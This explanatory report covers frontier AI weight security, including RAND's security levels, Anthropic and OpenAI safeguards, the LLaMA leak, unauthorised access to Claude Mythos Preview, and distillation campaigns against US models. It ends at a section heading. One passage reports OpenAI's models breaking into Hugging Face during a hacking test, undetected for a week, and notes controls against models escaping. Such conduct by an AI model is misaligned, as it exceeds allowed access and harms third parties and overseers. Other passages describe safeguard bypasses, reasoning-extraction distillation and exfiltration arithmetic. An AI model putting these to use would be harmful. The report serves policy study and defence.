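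RAND's scores are also dated, and those for the weaker classes of attacker are probably now too low for attacks that use zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. States have long had an advantage in finding these flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. A criminal group with such a model could do some of what only states could do in 2024, although defenders can use the same tools.

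### From SL1 to SL5

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. It generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant attack vector, then adjusted the resulting lists with the experts. Each level includes all the countermeasures from the levels below it. RAND offered the lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and warned against treating them as a complete standard.

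SL1 should stop amateurs, but RAND considered it unreliable against anyone but the most trivial attackers. At this level, staff use two-factor authentication, and the company encrypts the weights and installs software updates within about two weeks. Companies get much of this by using modern software and a large cloud provider.

SL2 should stop professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The developer keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy on its network, and has an outside firm test its defences. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. The main gap at SL2 is protection against the company's own staff, whom RAND counted among the biggest risks for a developer at this level.

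SL3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorised staff can use them only through interfaces that make copying difficult. For instance, a researcher might send inputs to the model and receive its outputs without being able to open the weights file. RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a limit on the output, at most 50 to have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 to make copies. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

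At SL3, RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. It recommends four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has an even chance of breaking any one layer, and breaking one doesn't help with the next, the chance of reaching the weights is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. Real layers are rarely so independent, since one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several. RAND therefore wanted testers to attack each layer separately and to treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

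SL4 should stop the routine operations of states. The developer physically separates the computers that hold the weights from everything else and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave them. It also adopts confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs only code the developer has already approved, and releases only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, although it was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips in mid-2024. The developer would also need a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto commercial decisions.

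SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). The developer would train its models on a network with no outside connection, post armed guards and let nobody work on the system alone. To serve customers, it would need tamper-proof devices that can run a model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no such device and concluded that SL5 was not currently possible. The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

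### Why limiting outgoing data protects a large file

Model weights are very large, so a developer can make them hard to steal by limiting the rate at which data can leave the computers that store them. The time needed to steal them is the file size divided by that rate.

Some frontier models had already reached one terabyte in 2024. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy a file of that size in 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, quite possibly before anybody noticed. RAND gave the example of a server limited to sending out 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the same file would take 10¹² ÷ (4 × 10⁵) = 2.5 million hours, or 285 years.

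A thief may not need the whole file, however. Developers often store each weight with more precision than the model needs, so a compressed copy can work nearly as well. Part of a model may also be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief could use a copy a tenth the size of the original or smaller.

| Rate at which data can leave | Whole model (1,000 GB) | Usable copy (100 GB) |
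|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 GB a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

RAND suggested a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need eight years to remove a usable copy of the weights, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. Fifty full quotas would also be 60 times RAND's suggested total limit of 1% of the weights a year. A developer therefore has to cap the total as well as each researcher's quota.

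The limit is useful even if it stretches the theft to months or years rather than decades. A transfer that takes months gives the security team many chances to notice it. A stolen model also loses value as rivals catch up, so after eight years a newer model available for download would be more useful to the thief.

At SL4, hardware limits the data leaving the protected computers each year, including answers to customers, to something like 5% of the size of the weights. The experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 characters a second. If each customer receives 200 characters a second, the system can serve eight customers at a time. RAND allowed developers to run several protected sites, each with a copy of the model, but developers would have to guard every additional site. The limit is therefore much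 easier to apply to a model in research or internal use than to a popular commercial service.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025, Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching protection to a model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards. It adopted them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

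Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Company devices block programs that Anthropic has not approved. The company also began to limit how much data can leave the systems that store its weights. In its announcement, it called these limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove a model before being detected.

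These measures have much in common with RAND's SL3, including similar staffing. RAND asked for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles.

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ most in the attackers they cover. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. SL3 makes no such exception for insiders. Requiring a second person's approval should make theft harder for these employees too, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences would stop them.

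Anthropic leaves out states and state-level groups because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is plausible for a government that already has weapons laboratories, but much less reassuring about employees, because an engineer with access could sell the model to the kind of group it would help most.

Anthropic later weakened the commitment behind the standard. Its 2025 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so inadequate security was a reason to stop. The Future of Life Institute criticised version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in 2026, for retreating from the commitment to pause. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Anthropic can keep all its security controls under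 the newer policy, but it is less firmly committed to stopping if they prove inadequate.

### OpenAI's requirements for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened its security in the summer of 2026 for a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The term comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which said that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

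OpenAI's new requirements applied during development as well as at release. In August OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and adding encryption and other protection for the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. After some training and evaluation had resumed under the strictest safeguards, OpenAI said a significant number of tasks still had to be moved to the more secure systems. It released the model on 3 September.

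Many of these controls are meant to keep a model from escaping on its own as well as to keep thieves out. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and then paused the training of new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolation. The incident did not involve stolen weights, but the slow detection is a bad sign for weight security, because limits on outgoing data are useful mainly if somebody notices unusual traffic quickly.

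OpenAI's measures are hard to place on RAND's scale. Isolation, encryption and restricted networks appear at several levels, and the levels differ in how strictly a developer applies them: how many people can reach the weights, how much data can leave, and whether hardware or only software enforces the limit. The company's list of new controls includes none of these details and does not specify a class of attacker.

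### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, and must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which follows the logic of marginal risk.

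California's SB 53, also from 2025, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a level of security, so a company could comply with a plan that would stop criminals but not states. But it makes it harder for a company to promise strong protection and secretly provide less.

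### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about weight security comes from the developers. But outside experts reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, and the company hires specialists to attack its systems. It also holds several general security certifications that require audits, but these were not designed to show whether a company could keep a model's weights from an OC3 attacker. Anthropic's list of remaining work includes reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them.

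The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with commitments to outside audits, but found that company frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent ones. The institute based its grades on public documents and questionnaires that the companies filled in, not on inspections.

Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a conference talk in May, that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. She knows the companies well but stressed that this was her own estimate. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three years. According to the talk, researchers at some companies still had weights on their laptops, which suggests that even SL2 was incomplete in places.

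Secrecy about security is partly justified, because a full public description of a company's defences would help attackers. For SL4, RAND advised developers to treat significant details as sensitive. Independent auditors could inspect the system in private and publish only which attackers it would probably stop. Outsiders would learn much more from that than from a list of controls.

The known losses are not enough to judge how good the defences are. RAND knew of one definite leak of a model among the most capable of its time, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed theft of weights, but insiders have taken other things. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. RAND noted that most intrusions by the most capable attackers go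 on for years before anyone discovers them, so a theft in 2025 might not come to light until much later.

### Objections to the higher levels

If no company can reach SL5 alone, the most capable states can probably steal any model they want badly enough. RAND expected developers to need help from the national security community, and Thiergart agreed that industry and government would have to build SL5 together. She thought the usual government methods might not suit AI companies, because security clearances take too long and a large share of the technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought it unclear whether a company could still run a model for customers at SL5.

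This is a good reason to doubt that SL5 will arrive soon, but a weaker reason to neglect the lower levels. A developer at SL3 can stop many criminals even if it cannot stop a determined state, and criminals are more likely than states to sell or publish what they steal. Each improvement also forces states to spend more, which matters because even the strongest states can mount only a few top-priority operations. RAND advised developers who will need the higher levels within a few years to start the slowest work, such as redesigning data centres, while completing the lower levels. A government that helps protect a model may want a say in its use, and a developer whose own government might seize the weights would gain little from that government's help.

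Strict security also slows research. At SL4, developers must wait at least 24 hours before changing the software that handles access to the weights, and the most popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review. Some safety research is affected too. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, gives users full access to the weights and so doesn't meet even SL3. Thiergart thought that dividing information among staff as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical.

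Better tools can reduce these drawbacks but not remove them. RAND thought well-designed interfaces could ease the dispute over how many people should have access, because they let researchers run many experiments without reading the weights. Anthropic reported that its stricter review of code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped check routine changes, but this is the company's judgement of its own controls, which were fairly mild. OpenAI's experience with Astra was more disruptive because it had to stop work that did not meet the new requirements. It moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, which was sensible because that research is the most important not to delay.

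Securing the weights of a model that may be published gives evaluators time to find out what it can do before the developer decides whether to release it. If someone steals or leaks the weights first, the developer loses that choice. RAND accepted that once a model is public, there is no value in guarding particular copies.

The objection is harder to answer when a rival publishes an equivalent model. Thiergart argued that security would remain important even if China caught up, because rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other's models and training data. Her argument depends on AI systems taking over much of AI research, so that a delay of weeks could decide who leads. Even if she is right, security would then protect the developer's own position and do little to stop people misusing the model its rival had published.

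## LLaMA and Claude Mythos Preview: limiting a model to approved users

A developer can secure its own computers and still lose control of a model through the people it approves to use it. In 2023 Meta let selected researchers download the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week anyone could download them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but kept the weights. Unauthorised users gained access on the first day, though nobody has reported theft of the weights. Nearly five months passed before the public could download a model with roughly similar hacking abilities, and by stricter measures the wait was longer.

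### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta wanted outside researchers to study problems such as bias and false statements, which is easier with the weights than through an API. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved researchers case by case. Government officials and members of civil society could also get access, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

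On 3 March somebody posted a torrent link to LLaMA on the web forum 4chan. A torrent lets people copy a file directly from one another's computers. Meta had begun taking requests for access only a week earlier, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

Careful screening would probably not have kept the weights private for long. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta approves 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Screening lowers the risk from each person, but each new recipient adds to the total risk, and one leak is enough to make the weights available to everyone.

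People soon built on LLaMA. Researchers at Stanford University turned it into a chatbot called Alpaca, which they took down shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers. A group based at the University of California, Berkeley, trained another chatbot, Vicuna, and had published version 1.3 by June. Other people used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate their conversations on Tinder. Some of this might have happened without the leak, since Meta meant to approve university researchers, but it did not mean to approve the 4chan users who claimed to be running LLaMA at home.

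On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful risk assessment, although it should have expected the model to spread. As an example, they said that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused the same request. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead.

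Apart from the Tinder profiles and Alpaca's bad answers, the senators' letter describes no actual misuse of LLaMA. The senators wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting it. Their examples of malware, phishing and financial fraud involved ChatGPT, a closed model. Criminals could therefore already use ChatGPT for these crimes, which suggests that LLaMA added only a modest risk, although OpenAI could ban abusive users and Meta could not. Some misuse of LLaMA may also have gone undetected, because three months was a short time to find it and fraud victims rarely learn which model wrote the message.

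Meta soon stopped trying to restrict its models to approved researchers. It published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, with some conditions on their use, according to a table of models by the research organisation Epoch AI. The leak may have made that decision easier, but Meta also had commercial reasons. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's success.

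The restriction on LLaMA thus delayed public access by about a week. Perfect security would probably have extended the delay to three to five months, because Falcon-40B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates that was somewhat smaller than the largest LLaMA, came out on 25 May, and Llama 2 followed in July. Since the letter found so little misuse, losing those extra months of delay probably mattered little. Losing them would be much more serious with a model that could break into computers.

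### Giving access without the weights

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model could do this because it was generally good at understanding and changing complex software. Anthropic had not built it specifically for hacking, so other developers were likely to reach the same point simply by making their models better at programming. In the announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

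Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave the makers of important software early access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

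Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They sent it code and instructions and got its answers, but never received the weights. Anthropic therefore had fewer places to protect than Meta had with LLaMA, although it had to rely on its cloud providers' security as well as its own.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose these partners first because it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

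Even so, only about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools. A small team may maintain a program that millions of people use but not be well known enough to be invited. Z.ai made a similar objection in August when it announced its own model, GLM-5.3, arguing that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

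Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Anthropic did benefit from the publicity, but independent tests supported its claim of a large advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, said Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

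### The unauthorised users

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had been using it for two weeks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

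The group gained access to Mythos without a sophisticated attack. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this member's access with information about Anthropic's past practices and guessed where to find the model online. Other hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group was reportedly still using Mythos when the story appeared.

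Anthropic said on 22 April that it was investigating reported access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. These reports described unauthorised use of the model, but none described a theft of its weights. Bloomberg's source also said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity purposes. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from one anonymous person, and the group had good reason to play down what it had done.

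David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily a random online group had done so. His first point is stronger. The calculation for LLaMA also applies to hosted access, because each additional user raises the chance that someone shares a login.

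Meta could not recall LLaMA, but Anthropic can close a misused account, check what the user asked for and change how its contractors connect. It can also cut off all users at once, as it did later in 2026 when the US government, under export-control rules, ordered it to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic restored access for some American organisations when the government agreed, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

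Closing an account does not undo what its user has already found, and two weeks is long enough for a skilled user to find serious flaws using a model like Mythos. For a dangerous hosted model, detecting unauthorized use quickly is therefore almost as important as preventing it.

### How far open models were behind

The best available estimates of how soon others could release an equivalent of Mythos Preview come from comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

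In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient test. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raised the average gap to six months.

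Epoch AI gave other reasons why four months might be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and developers sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did in April.

A general score is also a poor guide to a specific dangerous ability. AISI measured hacking ability separately in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6,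 released in February.

AISI also let the models attack simulated networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI thought its results slightly understated the open models' abilities because it had not tried to get the best possible performance out of them.

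| Estimate | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks (GLM-5.2) | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures directly measures the delay for Mythos Preview. AISI said that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump of April 2026. Even if the gap averages five months, the wait could be much longer after an unusually large advance.

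### When others caught up with Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found the two comparable on its hacking tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. But a June essay by Epoch AI put Mythos Preview well ahead at turning flaws into working attacks, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. GPT-5.5's users depended on OpenAI's service, so the company could monitor them and refuse dangerous requests. Restricting Mythos Preview may therefore have delayed people who wanted a hosted model by little more than two weeks, while attackers who wanted to avoid supervision had to wait for downloadable weights.

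GLM-5.3 was the most plausible candidate for the first downloadable model in the same class as Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding flaws than planned and first needed stronger safeguards. The weights became available for download on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. If GLM-5.3 counts, the first downloadable one was released less than three months after that forecast.

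How GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos 5 depends on the task. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% on one test against 83.8% for Mythos 5. It was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on another test against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was an improved version of Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 would probably compare somewhat better with the original. Nobody had independently checked these figures when Z.ai announced them.

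Anthropic accepted that the delay was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

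Epoch AI was more cautious. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so by that measure no open model had fully caught up. A fair estimate is therefore that, after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, nearly five months passed without a downloadable model as good at finding flaws, and longer without one as good at exploiting them.

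Keeping the weights private accounts for at least some of that time. Even if Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to every customer, the public would still have had to wait for another developer's open model. Limiting access to approved users prevented misuse of Mythos through ordinary accounts during the months before Anthropic had safeguards it trusted. It may also have made the model harder to copy from its answers, but the evidence does not show how much harder.

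That period lasted less than five months. On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for a general release. By 11 June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards that block or limit dangerous uses. Anthropic continued to restrict Mythos models to vetted organisations, and in November Ding and Anderson reported that Mythos Preview was still not generally available.

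Safeguards on a public model can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's models in July, the safeguards on Fable and Claude Opus misclassified some of its analysis as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic has tried to solve this by letting security professionals apply for access with fewer restrictions, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply.

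### How much defenders fixed

By 22 May, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated serious or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

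Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious or critical. By late May, security specialists had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated.

Anthropic had reported 530 serious or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (about 14%). The figure is low partly because the count was made early, when maintainers normally have 90 days to act before the finder makes a flaw public, and partly because Anthropic probably missed some fixes. But some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough. A faster model cannot shorten the delay much if the same few volunteers must check every report. Anthropic therefore began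 to shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them.

It is also hard to know how many of these fixes required Mythos. Epoch AI found that disclosed flaws rose sharply after the launch, but its June essay noted that defenders had also begun spending much more to find them. Companies using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a new Anthropic security product. The numbers are not directly comparable, because these companies were repairing their own code, which is quicker than reporting a flaw to a volunteer. Still, the fixes show that defenders could do a great deal with models that Anthropic had not restricted.

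A fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Open-source projects usually add a fix to their public code before they send the finished update to users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Software makers who spent the five months only finding flaws therefore gained less than those who also learned to deliver fixes faster.

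## Distillation campaigns against US models: copying capability through ordinary access

GLM-5.3 was the first downloadable model that could find software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, and its developer, Z.ai, may have used Claude to help build it. Anthropic said in October 2026 that Z.ai had tried to copy abilities from Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

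Distillation requires only ordinary accounts, so Z.ai would not have needed to steal Claude's weights to copy its capabilities. In 2026 American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. The evidence that some copying took place is fairly detailed, but how much the copiers gained is much less clear.

### How one model learns from another's answers

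Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. To distil the teacher, a developer sends it many questions, stores the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student gives the teacher's tokens a high probability. For an answer of n tokens, training tries to make this sum small:

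loss = −[log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ]

Here q₁ is the probability the student assigns to the first token of the teacher's answer, q₂ the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum, but only 0.1 once training has raised that probability to 90%. After enough examples, the student answers similar questions much as the teacher would, but it learns little about subjects that nobody asked the teacher about.

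Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. These steps are especially valuable training data because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A student model trained only on the solution to an equation has to infer the method. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to hide the full reasoning from customers.

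A developer can also use the teacher model to write tasks or grade the student model's answers. The student attempts a task many times, the teacher grades the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. This is less like copying, since the student learns from its own attempts, but it still saves the developer the work of building a good grader.

### What providers allow

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* points out that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer customers official ways to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts distillation as authorised if a company does it with its own models or a permissive licence allows it.

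OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that distillation itself is not illegal. The clearest complaints are therefore about broken terms and fraudulent accounts. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials also warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection of model output could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments.

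Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. American companies also use their rivals' answers. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

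### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives figures for each developer.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Grounds for blaming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, and avoiding politically sensitive topics | Request data led to specific researchers |
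| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, and vision | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths, and Anthropic detected its campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

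Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It described the evidence in the post but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. The account is still fairly persuasive, because Anthropic could see the traffic directly and gave several independent reasons for each attribution. Anthropic could not see what the companies did with the answers.

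Anthropic and OpenAI made further accusations in September. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI described an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. It said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of this campaign, but it did not know whether all the operators belonged to a single actor, and it did not claim that every request had succeeded. The operators did not break its encryption or get into a database, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no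 hard evidence of the link to Moonshot.

### The September advisory

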